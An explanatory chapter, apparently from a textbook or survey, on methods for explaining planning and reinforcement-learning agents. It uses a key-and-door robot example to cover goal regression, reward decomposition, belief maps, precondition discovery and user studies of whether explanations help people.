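So far the key has always been there for the robot to take. To allow for a missing key, we add the fact key-on-floor and make it a precondition of take-key. We then use goal regression, which works backwards from the goal to the conditions under which an action leads to it.

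The goal is in-B. Enter achieves it if the door is open, so any state with door-open is worth 1. Unlock makes door-open true if the robot has the key, so has-key is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Take-key makes has-key true if the key is on the floor, so key-on-floor is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Call-porter also makes door-open true and has no precondition, so every remaining state is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.70. Sorting the conditions by value gives the complete value function:

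| Condition | Value | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| door-open | 1 | enter |
| otherwise, has-key | 0.9 | unlock |
| otherwise, key-on-floor | 0.81 | take-key |
| otherwise | 0.70 | call-porter |

To find the value of a state, we read down the list and stop at the first condition that holds. The first three conditions are the same as those in the proof for take-key, but with numbers attached. Unlike the proof, the list changes if the porter's fee falls to 0.05, because call-porter then moves above key-on-floor. Call-porter has no precondition, so it applies to every state not covered by an earlier condition, and the key-on-floor condition disappears.

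The list also leaves out facts that don't matter. If the planning model records whether the hall light is on, a table with one entry per state doubles in length, but the list stays the same. Shaping with a potential of −5 outside the room changes the four values to 6, 5.9, 5.81 and 5.70 but does not change the conditions.

### Learning about many states at once

Dietterich and Flann (1997), in *Explanation-Based Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, recognised that goal regression and the Bellman equation are closely related. In reinforcement learning, a Bellman backup uses the value of one state to update the value of the state before it. Goal regression does this for a whole set of states at a time.

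Their illustration comes from LEX2, an explanation-based learning program that solved integrals. Suppose it solves ∫5x² dx by moving the 5 outside the integral and then applying the power rule. By working backwards through these two steps, the program can learn from this one solution that the same steps would solve ∫kxⁿ dx for any k and any n except −1, which is an infinite set of problems.

But LEX2, like explanation-based learning in general, kept conditions without values. It would apply the same rule to ∫0x dx, although other steps solve that problem with less work. Most programs of this kind kept using the first rule they had learned, so a poor first solution led to a poor policy. Q-learning keeps values but not conditions, and Dietterich and Flann proposed to keep both.

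They tested the combination in a maze of 17 rows and 22 columns. The robot could take one step for a cost of 1, go straight until it reached a wall for 3, or follow a wall to its end for 5, and it earned 100 at the goal. From every cell where going straight north ends at the goal, the value is at least 97. The program can therefore assign 97 to a whole rectangle of cells in one update. They also applied the method to a chess ending with a king against a king and rook, where three general patterns stood for 18,704 winning positions. The number of updates that made a difference fell sharply in each case:

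| Problem | Updating single states | Updating regions |
|---|---|---|
| The maze | 513 | 88 |
| The maze with each cell split into 100 | 39,725 | 277 |
| King against king and rook | 706,584 | 13,619 |

Updating a region takes more work than updating a single state, so the real saving is smaller than these figures suggest, but Dietterich and Flann didn't measure the running time. Still, both methods found the best policy in the maze, and the regions represented its values exactly. A neural network that generalises across states usually gives only approximate values.

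### From rectangles to logic

A rectangle can describe a set of states in a maze, but a robot that moves parcels needs conditions such as "some box is on a truck". *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order MDPs* (Boutilier, Reiter and Price, 2001) describes sets of states with formulas of first-order logic. Its method handles actions with uncertain outcomes by working backwards through each possible outcome and weighting the results by their probabilities. It produces a logical description of the best policy and its values without listing every state. A related method, in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations*, stores values and policies as decision trees and does one calculation for each leaf instead of one for each state.

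*Practical Solution Techniques for First-order MDPs* (Sanner and Boutilier, 2008) works through an example in which trucks carry boxes between cities. The agent earns a reward of 10 at every step while at least one box is in Paris, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Driving always succeeds, but loading and unloading succeed only 90% of the time.

Suppose the agent unloads a box. Afterwards there is a box in Paris if one was there already, or if this box was on a truck in Paris and the unloading succeeded. Looking one step ahead, a box already in Paris is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. A box on a truck in Paris is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, where one 0.9 is the discount and the other is the chance of success. Repeating this step for all the actions until the values settle gives the full list:

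| Condition | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Some box is in Paris | do nothing | 100 |
| Otherwise, a box is on a truck in Paris | unload it | 89.0 |
| Otherwise, a box is on a truck elsewhere | drive to Paris | 80.0 |
| Otherwise, a box and a truck are in the same city | load the box | 72.0 |
| Otherwise, there is a box in one city and a truck in another | drive to the box | 64.7 |
| Otherwise | do nothing | 0 |

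(The Bellman equation gives about 71.3 for loading and 64.2 for driving to the box, so two of the published values seem slightly too high.)

From the second row to the fifth, each action moves the agent up one row if it succeeds. The rows above "load the box" therefore show that the agent loads the box in order to drive it to Paris and unload it there.

The same six rows work for any number of boxes, trucks and cities. An ordinary table would need a row for every combination of facts. Even with only three boxes, three cities and two trucks, Sanner and Boutilier count 21 facts that can each be true or false, which gives more than two million rows.

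### When the list grows too long

Random outcomes can split the conditions into small pieces. Dietterich and Flann give an example in which an action leads to one region with probability 0.2 and to another with probability 0.8. If the first region contains states worth 10 and 20, and the second contains states worth 8 and 12, the starting region may split into four parts, worth 8.4, 10.4, 11.6 and 13.6. Each part can split again at the next step back.

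In Dietterich and Flann's maze, a region contained 5.27 cells on average when every action worked as intended. When the robot sometimes moved sideways instead, the average fell to 1.24, although they had also removed the wall-following actions for this test. They thought sideways errors were unusually harmful because they make otherwise irrelevant facts relevant. When the errors sent the robot in the opposite direction, the average was 2.49 cells. But when the distance it travelled was random, which is common with real robots, every region shrank to a single cell, so the list was as long as the table it was meant to replace.

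To combine two lists of logical conditions, a program has to pair every condition in one with every condition in the other. Some pairs contain conditions that contradict each other, so they describe no possible state and the program should delete them. But no program can detect every contradiction in first-order logic. Sanner and Boutilier used a theorem prover with a time limit and accepted that some useless conditions would remain, which would leave the list correct but harder to read.

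The length of the list also depends on the goal. If the goal is to have some box in Paris, the agent needs to deliver only one, so six rows are enough. If the agent has to deliver every box, the value depends on how many are left and where they are, so a list that covers any number of boxes would need a new condition for each number and would be infinitely long.

Sanner and Boutilier therefore approximated the value of a state as a weighted sum of simpler functions, each a short list of conditions, and used linear programming to choose the weights. They tested their planner on problems from the 2004 and 2006 international planning competitions. We can still read each of the simpler functions, but several of them contribute to the value, so no single chain of conditions accounts for it.

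Later researchers extended symbolic dynamic programming to continuous quantities and to problems where the agent can't observe the whole state. By 2017, the method had a rich literature (Khardon and Sanner, *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference*, 2017).

All these methods need a correct model of the actions, which the learned robot doesn't have. Dietterich and Flann note that if an action is missing a precondition, the regions come out too large. The rusted lock is therefore a problem here, as it was for the planner, because the robot's list would give has-key a value of 0.9 even when the key can't turn. Dietterich and Flann suggested using regions where a model is available and ordinary Q-learning elsewhere. The robot could then have readable conditions for the key and the door, but only learned numbers for steering around people in the hall.

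## What explanations can be drawn from a learned value function?

An agent without a model of its actions can still learn more than one number for each action. A Q-value is a sum over future rewards, and several methods keep parts of that sum separate during learning.

### Splitting the value by kind of reward

The robot's rewards have two sources, entering room B and paying the porter. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed that a designer should list such sources as separate reward types and have the agent learn one Q-value for each. The parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

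| Action at the start | Entering | Fee | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| take-key | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| wait | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| call-porter | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.70 |

Subtracting the call-porter row from the take-key row gives −0.09 for entering and +0.20 for the fee. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this a reward difference explanation. It supplies the breakdown missing from the plain Q-values, so it is a good contrastive explanation of why the robot took the key instead of calling the porter.

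Such a list can get long. For example, an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose one action beats another by 5, 3 and 1 on three types and loses by 5.5 and 0.5 on two others. The disadvantages total 6, so the advantages of 5 and 3 are enough. The explanation also includes the fewest disadvantages that make both of these advantages necessary. Here the 5.5 is enough, because it outweighs the 5 that would remain without the 3, so the user sees three reasons instead of five.

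The split also removes the confusion that shaping rewards cause. If shaping has its own reward type, shaping that raises every Q-value in the starting state by 5 only adds a column of 5s, which cancels when we subtract one row from another.

The parts show only how much of each type of reward the agent expects. Looking up a keypad code would have the same parts as taking the key: 0.81 for entering and 0 for the fee. If entering were the only reward, there would be only one part, and the decomposition would add nothing. So reward decomposition explains trade-offs, but it doesn't justify an action by showing how it leads to the goal. It also gives a small part of a causal explanation, because the agent adds up these parts and picks the action with the highest total, but it doesn't show how the network arrived at each part.

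### Why the parts must share a policy

The simplest way to learn the parts is to run Q-learning separately for each reward type and add the results. HRA, an earlier method developed to speed up learning, does this. In the robot example, it would overvalue waiting. For entering alone, the best first move is to call the porter, because the fee belongs to the other part. Waiting one step and then calling him is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For the fee alone, the best policy is never to call him, so waiting is worth 0. The total for waiting is therefore 0.81, the same as for taking the key, when it should be 0.729. The robot could wait forever, because the total includes the reward from calling the porter but leaves out his fee.

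Juozapaitis and colleagues observed a similar failure in CliffWorld, a grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. An agent trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the run ended. The separate values showed that the gold part added value to every move except the correct one. This was because taking the treasure would end the run, while after bumping into the wall the agent could still, in principle, collect gold, and yet it never went to get any.

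Their own method, drQ, uses the same next action for every part. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c of each type c and reaches state s′, the method makes two calculations:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest total Σ Q_c(s′, a′)

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_c(s, a) + α · [r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far each experience moves the old estimate. After waiting, take-key has the highest total, so the entering part for waiting becomes 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is the correct value.

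Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each part converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, an agent that keeps trying them all, and suitable learning rates. In CliffWorld, a version with neural networks also ended with almost no error, but the networks were linear, with a separate input for each cell of the grid, so they were close to tables. In the more complex game Lunar Lander, the drQ agent learned to land safely while the HRA agent got steadily worse.

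The parts of the value function that HRA learns can be wrong even when the agent acts well. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that an agent trained with HRA in a driving environment learned about as well as one trained without decomposition. That comparison measures performance, so it couldn't expose misleading parts.

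*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic agents, where one network chooses the actions and another estimates values to train it. The separate values can help a designer see what training encouraged, but they explain the agent's choice less directly, because the network that chooses the actions doesn't add them up.

### Counting future visits

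The states the agent expects to visit distinguish the key from the keypad, which reward types don't. Yau and colleagues recorded these expected visits during training in a belief map. For each action a in a state s, the map H(s, a) lists every state-action pair with the number of times the agent can expect to reach it. Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do.

The agent learns the map alongside its Q-values. Every time it updates Q(s, a), it also makes this update:

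H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the current pair and a 0 everywhere else, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. This is the Q-value update with a visit in place of the reward.

The robot's maps are short enough to write out. The table below adds up the visits for each action and leaves out the states:

| First action | wait | take-key | unlock | call-porter | enter | Visits × rewards |
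|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take-key | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 |
| wait | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 × 1 = 0.729 |
| call-porter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 × (−0.2) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.70 |

Multiplying the visits by the rewards gives back the Q-values. Yau and colleagues proved that this holds after every update, not just at the end of training, as long as the values and maps are stored in tables that start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. The proof is by induction. Both sides start at zero, and each update changes them in the same way. For example, if α is 0.5, the first time the robot enters the room, Q(enter) rises to 0.5 and the map records 0.5 of a visit to enter, so the two numbers agree even though both should be 1.

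A belief map therefore contains the futures that went into a Q-value even when the Q-value is wrong. The value 0.61 for call-porter could come from a porter who came only half the time or from a reliable one who charged 0.29, but the two cases have different maps. The map for call-porter contains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of a visit to take-key with the unreliable porter, because the robot had to fetch the key when he didn't come, and none with the reliable one.

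The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks. Yau and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the map, and both networks started with random weights. The map and the Q-values therefore disagreed from the start, so the induction lacked its base case. A table that starts with random numbers still converges to the right visits eventually, but two networks that approximate their targets can end up with different errors. Yau and colleagues found the approximate maps informative, but they warned that a wrong map could lead someone to attribute to an agent an intention it doesn't have, and to "correct" the agent needlessly.

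Maps also grow quickly. For the cartpole task, the Q-network had two outputs, while the map network had 648. Yau and colleagues acknowledged that the method suits small problems that are easy to draw. For larger problems, they suggested counting visits to concepts, so that a chess program could explain a move by saying it will lead to a pinned knight.

A belief map also loses the order of events. An entry of 0.81 could be a certain visit two steps from now or a 90% chance of a visit one step from now. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) addresses this with a separate learned prediction for each future time step. For the robot, the predictions would be that it unlocks the door at the next step and enters at the one after. The method also learns predictions for actions the agent doesn't choose, so a user can compare what would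 follow from each action. Ruggeri and colleagues report that the explanations were accurate in their experiments.

A list of future states doesn't show which ones matter, whatever their order. If the robot passes a window between the key and the door, the window appears in its map of future states along with the key. A causal link would leave out the window. The robot also never consults the map when it chooses an action. When values are stored in a table, the map accurately records where a Q-value came from, so it helps with a causal explanation, but it doesn't show what the key was for.

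### Finding a missing precondition

Someone who knew that the unlock action requires the key could work out what the key was for. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to find such preconditions without writing a planning model. The user suggests an alternative plan, and a program explains in the user's own terms why that plan fails or has a higher cost than the agent's.

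First, people supply examples of concepts such as "holding the key", and a classifier learns to recognise each one in the agent's states, which may be images. Suppose the user then asks why the robot doesn't unlock the door immediately. The program takes four steps:

1. It runs the user's plan to the point where it fails, and lists the concepts that are absent there. In this case they might be "holding the key", "light on" and "door open".
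2. It samples other states by making random moves from states in the two plans.
3. Whenever unlock works in a sampled state, it crosses out every listed concept that is absent from that state.
4. It reports a concept that is still on the list. If none is left, the user's vocabulary has no word for the reason.

If unlock works once in the dark with the door closed, that rules out "light on" and "door open". "Holding the key" remains, so the explanation is that unlock failed because the robot wasn't holding the key.

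A concept can also survive by luck, so the program calculates a confidence for each one. Let p be the current probability that the concept is a precondition, and f the share of all states in which it is present. After the program sees the action work in a state where the concept is present, the probability becomes

new p = p / [p + f · (1 − p)]

Suppose p starts at 0.5. If the robot holds the key in half of all states, five such observations raise p to 0.97. If a concept is present in 95% of states, five observations raise p to only 0.56, because the concept would probably have been there anyway. Because the classifiers make mistakes, the full version lowers p when a concept seems absent instead of ruling the concept out at once.

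The formula assumes that concepts other than preconditions are equally common whether or not the action works, which is often false. If the key hangs on a red ribbon, "holding the ribbon" is present every time the unlock action works, and it gets the same confidence as "holding the key".

When the user's plan works but costs more than the agent's, the program looks for concepts that give an action a high cost. In an example based on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's plan costs 20 in total, and the user suggests attacking a skull instead of jumping over it. The explanation is that attacking costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left. The program estimates this minimum from the lowest cost in its samples, so the claim could be too strong if the samples missed a lower-cost case.

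Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four failing plans in Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The program found the correct precondition or cost in every case. Its confidence was lowest, at 0.511, for a precondition that was present in most states, but the program eliminated all the other candidates after about 100 samples. The researchers chose the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves, while those for Sokoban came from students who had played it. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate. These results show that the method can pick the right concept from a list that contains it, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work for a user whose initial vocabulary lacks that concept.

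### Does the precondition belong to the agent?

The samples come from what Sreedharan and colleagues call the agent's model, which can be either a neural network that the agent has learned and uses to predict what its actions will do, or an ordinary simulator. If the agent plans with a learned network, sampling from that network reveals the preconditions the agent works with, including false ones. An agent that learns only Q-values has no such network, so the samples have to come from the simulator, and the resulting precondition is a fact about the game.

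The tests were of this second kind. The researchers produced the plans by playing the games themselves, and the explanations were just as good without a trained agent. The confidence measure gives the probability that a concept is a precondition, not that the agent relied on it. The method can therefore support a justification and a contrastive explanation, but not a causal one. The researchers also allow the classifiers to work on a network's internal activations, but detecting "holding the key" there wouldn't prove that it affected the choice.

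Madumal and colleagues introduced action-influence models in 2020. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes such a model as a diagram of how variables in the environment affect each other, with the agent's actions attached. For the robot, arrows would run from take-key to has-key, then to door-open, in-B and the reward, much like a planner's chain of causal links. Madumal and colleagues defined the arrows by hand, while Yu and colleagues (2023) learned them from the agent's interactions with its environment. In both cases the arrows describe the environment, and the agent can choose an action without using them.

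### Rules that make the choice

Another approach is to give the agent a policy that people can read. The robot's policy could be three rules:

```
if door-open, then enter
otherwise, if has-key, then unlock
otherwise, take-key
```

If these rules control the robot, they are a faithful causal explanation of its choice. It took the key because the door was closed and it had no key. None of the other methods can establish this much. But the last rule leaves out what the key is for, just as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline left out the drug's effect on teeth. It also leaves out the porter, so someone who expected the robot to call him learns nothing about his fee. The user needs to know the actions' effects to turn the rules into a justification, and their costs to compare the actions.

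The survey lists 54 works that directly learn a readable policy, such as a set of rules, a decision tree, an equation or a program. Another 34 start with an unreadable policy and train a readable copy of it. If the original network continues to control the agent, the copy is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong wherever the two disagree. The survey places a 2018 method by Verma and colleagues, which produces policies as programs, among the copies, but Baier and colleagues cite it as an example of learning policies that are interpretable in themselves. Whether the program causally explains the agent's actions depends on whether it or the network controls the agent afterwards.

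In three of the surveyed works, a planner chooses symbolic steps and a separate learned policy carries out each one. A proof could then show why the planner chose "fetch the key", but it wouldn't explain how the robot moved its arm.

### What the agent looked at

When the agent acts on images, the most common explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that most affected the choice. The survey lists 32 works that use saliency maps, compared with ten that explain an action by its expected rewards. Greydanus and colleagues (2018) blur small areas of the image in turn and measure how much the policy or the value changes. Other methods trace the influence of each pixel back through the network, or add a component that makes the network attend to certain areas.

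In an example from Ms. Pac-Man, the agent moves right, and the map highlights Ms. Pac-Man and the pills on her right, but not the symbol for her spare life. This is partial evidence for a causal explanation, because a change to the pills would have changed the agent's output. For the robot, a saliency map would probably highlight the key. But it would look the same for a robot that is rewarded for collecting keys and never goes near the door, because the map shows what the robot looked at and not what it expected to happen. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) makes this objection, that saliency maps don't account for the agent's future intention.

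Other methods generate a similar image in which the agent would have acted differently. These images can be hard to interpret. To explain why the agent moved right and not left, one method produced a screen without Ms. Pac-Man. A later method, by Huber and colleagues (2023), placed her in a safe spot on the left, which could at least occur in the game.

### Explaining an agent from the outside

Sometimes nobody can inspect the agent or knows its rewards. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) explain an agent using only observations of its behaviour. They describe each state by a few facts and count how often each action and next state follow it. The user then guesses a desire the agent might have, such as entering when the door is open. The agent's "intention" in a state is the probability that it goes on to fulfil that desire from there.

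Suppose we watch the robot 100 times. In 80 runs it takes the key and enters room B, and in the other 20 it drives to its charger. Its intention to enter is 0.8 at the start and 1 once it has the key. Taking the key raises the intention by 0.2, so the explanation is that the robot took the key in order to enter.

If the robot gets in on every run, its intention by this measure is already 1 at the start, and no action can raise it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also calculate the chance that an action leaves the intention at least as high as before, but waiting does that too. The graph therefore can't distinguish a useful step from an idle one if the agent always succeeds.

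The user also chooses a threshold below which an intention doesn't count. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on agents that cook onion soup in the game Overcooked, and guessed that each wanted to start a pot, add onions and serve soup. In one kitchen, a trained agent never served the soup when it had the chance, which contradicted the guess that it wanted to serve soup.

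The explanations are based on statistics about the agent's behaviour, even though they sound like justifications. Two agents that behave alike have the same graph, whatever produced their actions. The researchers acknowledge that explaining why the agent didn't do something else probably requires a causal model, since the agent may never have tried the alternative while it was being observed.

### Which methods hold up?

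The proofs for drQ and belief maps still hold, but only for tabular methods. Reward decomposition is still in use, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists drQ among the methods for explaining learned agents in wireless networks, though its inclusion isn't evidence that its explanations are accurate there.

There is little basis for ranking the methods. The journal version of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, covers work up to 2024. Of the 238 papers it counts as directly in the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method. The survey describes one benchmark that scores methods for fidelity, stability and computing time. That benchmark covers only methods that measure the importance of input features, such as saliency maps, so it couldn't compare a belief map with reward decomposition.

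Baier and colleagues don't rank the methods in their overview either. They argue that, in principle, every method from one branch of the field could work in the others, and note that researchers have done very little to bring model reconciliation to reinforcement learning. For the robot, model reconciliation would mean finding the user's mistaken belief, perhaps that the porter is free, before choosing which part of the Q-value to explain. Whether an explanation helps also depends on who receives it, and only 55 of the 238 papers in the survey tested their method on users.

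## Do people understand agents better with these explanations?

People can read a proof tree or a list of rules and still may not understand the agent any better. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that no type of model is interpretable just because of its form. One kind of transparency, which he called simulatability, requires that a person can work through every step of the calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. A person could do that with the robot's three rules but not with ten thousand. By this standard, a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a small neural network.

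The history of chess programs supports him. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recall early programs that learned decision trees for chess endgames. The trees were entirely symbolic but so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

The layout of the rules matters too. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues that compared two ways of writing the same kind of rules. In a decision list, the rules are joined by "otherwise", as in the robot's policy, so a reader at the third rule has to remember that the first two didn't apply. In a decision set, each rule stands alone, as in "if the door is closed and the robot has the key, then unlock". People answered questions about decision sets faster and more accurately than questions about decision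 lists. Their written descriptions of what the rules picked out were three times as accurate with the sets.

Studies like this one measure whether people can use what they have read. Others measure how satisfied people are or how much they trust the agent. The two kinds of measure can give different results, because someone may trust a robot more after an explanation and still be unable to predict what it will do next.

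### Familiar names

The proof for take-key was still valid when we replaced its facts with p1, p2 and p3, but a reader could no longer tell from it what the action was for. Muggleton and colleagues tested how much names matter. They gave students short logic programs that defined four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each relation was called p, and the students had to work out what it meant from the definition.

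Half the programs used ordinary words such as "mother" and "father". The others used q1 and q2 instead, and replaced people's names with two-letter codes. Some programs also contained an extra relation, p1, which meant "parent" and made the definitions shorter. For each program, students answered seven questions about who was related to whom, and suggested a meaningful name for p. The analysis covered 78 cognitive science students, who had all taken a course in logic programming.

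Students who worked out the right name scored higher on all four programs:

| Relation | Average score with the right name | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 |

These scores don't show that finding a name causes understanding. As Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge, students who understood a program may have found it easier to name. A better test in the same experiment had some students name the relation before answering the questions and others afterwards. Naming it first didn't raise scores.

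The comparison between ordinary words and codes is more relevant to proofs. The paper concludes that familiar names made the programs easier to understand, although it doesn't give the average scores for the two versions. One possible reason is that readers who see "mother" and "father" can rely on what they already know about families and skip some of the logic. Someone who reads has-key in the robot's proof could do the same, as long as the name is accurate.

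Shorter definitions helped less than expected. The extra relation made a difference only for great-grandparent, which needs eight rules without it, and only when the names were codes and students hadn't been asked to name the relation first. That difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

### Learning a rule from a program

A second experiment in the same paper tested whether a program could teach people something they couldn't work out alone. Donald Michie proposed this in the 1980s as the highest standard for machine learning and called it "ultra-strong". A program meets it if people perform better after studying what the program has learned than after studying the same data themselves.

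Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem about which substances react to give off heat. They gave 22 students examples and asked them to find the rule. Only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After seeing the rule that a learning program had found from the same examples, those 21 students averaged 5.24.

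Practice probably accounts for little of that gain, even though the students took a similar test twice. Another 21 students, who did an unrelated task before seeing the rule, scored 4.33, which was not statistically significantly different from the first group's 5.24.

This is good evidence that people can apply a short rule they would not have found themselves. But all the students knew some logic programming, and the rule contained everything they needed to answer the questions. They were also classifying substances, which differs from understanding why an agent chose one action from a sequence.

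### The cognitive window

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues moved from classification to a game, where players have to think about later moves. They also considered whether an explanation could do harm. They measured its effect as the accuracy of people who study the explanation minus the accuracy of people who learn without it, so a negative result means the explanation made people less accurate.

They proposed that a set of rules helps people only if it lies inside a "cognitive window", which limits both how long the rules can be and how much effort they take to apply.

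The bound on length comes from the idea that people learn by searching through possible rules. Suppose there are m templates for a rule, p basic concepts to fill them with, and at most j conditions in each rule. The number of possible theories with n rules is then

mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

The experiment by Ai and colleagues used four templates, two basic concepts and at most two conditions, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible theories by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are 1,024 theories with two rules, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. People learn only part of a theory that has more rules than they can take in, and Ai and colleagues predicted that this would make them perform worse.

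Under the bound on effort, learned rules shouldn't help a player if applying them takes as much effort as working out the move from the basic rules of the game. Effort is roughly the number of symbols the player has to handle along the way. A noughts-and-crosses board, for example, counts as 10, with one for the board and one for each of its nine squares. Finding a single legal move counts as 34.

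### Trials with a disguised game

The first trials used ordinary noughts and crosses, with university students, pupils at a German middle school and online workers. The trials showed no consistent effect. Most of the adults already played well, and the explanations seemed to overwhelm the pupils.

Ai and colleagues therefore invented the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different. Players take turns claiming the nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

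A learning program found rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves. The rules use pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, the player should create two pairs and leave the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of the pairs, so the player completes the other. A player who knows this doesn't need to search through the opponent's replies. The rule for winning in three moves is longer. The player should create exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, in a way that then allows the two-move win.

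Everyone learned what a pair is and took a test of 15 positions. They then practised on nine positions and saw the correct answers. One group also received explanations, in words and pictures, of why one move was right and the other wrong. Finally, everyone took a second test of 15 positions. The main analysis covered 58 online workers, 29 in each group, whose scores on the first test were close to the average.

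| Moves needed to win | Rules in the explanation | Less effort than working it out? | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | no | no significant difference |
| Two | 2 | yes | better (p = 0.028) |
| Three | 7 | yes | worse (p = 0.005) |

So correct explanations from the same program improved people's play at one level of difficulty and harmed it at another. Only the longest set of rules made play worse. The one-move rule was outside the bound on effort, but it had no effect on play.

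The results are consistent with the cognitive window but test it only weakly. Ai and colleagues used written answers from the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could take in, so the bound on length wasn't fixed in advance. They concluded that online workers could manage two rules and students four. Only one set of rules exceeded this bound, and it also applied to the hardest positions, so we can't separate the effect of its length from the effect of the game's difficulty. The only evidence for the bound on effort is that the one-move rule showed no significant benefit, and a small trial could easily have missed one.

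A trial with University of Bamberg students was inconclusive. The analysis included only nine of them, seven who received explanations and two who didn't, and the fall in their scores wasn't significant.

Participants also found it hard to put the strategy into words. Some described why they had chosen particular moves, and the researchers graded the descriptions by how well they matched the learned rules. Nobody in any group gave a high-quality description of a three-move win. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 descriptions from online workers who had received explanations were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from those who hadn't. The researchers count both this difference and a larger one among the students as improvements, but the figures for online workers are practically the same.

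If the bound on length is even roughly right, it is a problem for proofs of long plans. The proof for opening the photo album had eight lines, and some steps in that domain had thousands of possible proofs. A program that gives a correct proof without considering its length could leave the reader worse off than if it had given no explanation.

### A proof for people connecting cables

None of these experiments tested a planner's proof. The most direct test of one involved an assistant for setting up a home theatre. *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, 2014) describes the assistant, which uses a planner to decide which cable goes into which socket. If the user asks why a step is necessary, the assistant builds a proof from causal links and task decompositions, using Seegebarth and colleagues' method, and turns it into ordinary sentences.

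Fifty-nine people used a fixed version of the assistant to connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. Of these, 30 also received two explanations at set points. The longer one gave the purpose of the step, which was to get the video signal from the Blu-ray player to the television. It then described the chain of causal links in plain language, following the signal through an adapter and a cable to the amplifier, and through another cable to the television. Both groups had the same assistant and the same instructions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanations.

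The explanations didn't help. People with explanations rated their certainty that they had connected everything correctly at 4.50 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.66 for people without them. People with explanations also had a slightly lower overall opinion of the assistant, at 25.8 out of 30 compared with 27.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The trial mainly measured confidence, so it can't show whether the explanations helped anyone understand the plan. Confidence didn't reliably indicate even whether the cables were in the right place, because some people said they were certain although they had forgotten to connect some cables. Nearly everyone was also confident without explanations, so the explanations could not have raised confidence much.

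The way the explanations were presented may have contributed to this result. They came unrequested, after the step they explained. Some participants clicked past without reading them, and many disliked the computer voice reading them aloud. Bercher and colleagues suggest that unrequested explanations may have annoyed people or made them suspect a trick. They still conclude that explanations appear to be an important and beneficial feature of such assistants. The only support for this in their data is a handful of favourable comments, since the ratings point slightly the other way. The trial shows that people liked the assistant as a whole, but nobody set up the home theatre without it, so we can't tell how much it helped.

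### Correcting a mistaken plan

Other trials measured what people could do with an explanation. Two used model reconciliation, which corrects the user's model of the task instead of tracing causal links. In both, the researchers first taught people a flawed planning model and had them make a plan, so that the researchers knew what each person believed.

In *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (2022), Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues told people that a truck used half as much fuel as it really did. After an explanation of the mistake, 32 of 35 people corrected their plans, compared with 9 of 37 in a group that learned only which steps were wrong. The explanation contained the missing fact about fuel, so the large difference isn't surprising, but it shows that people could use the correction once they had it.

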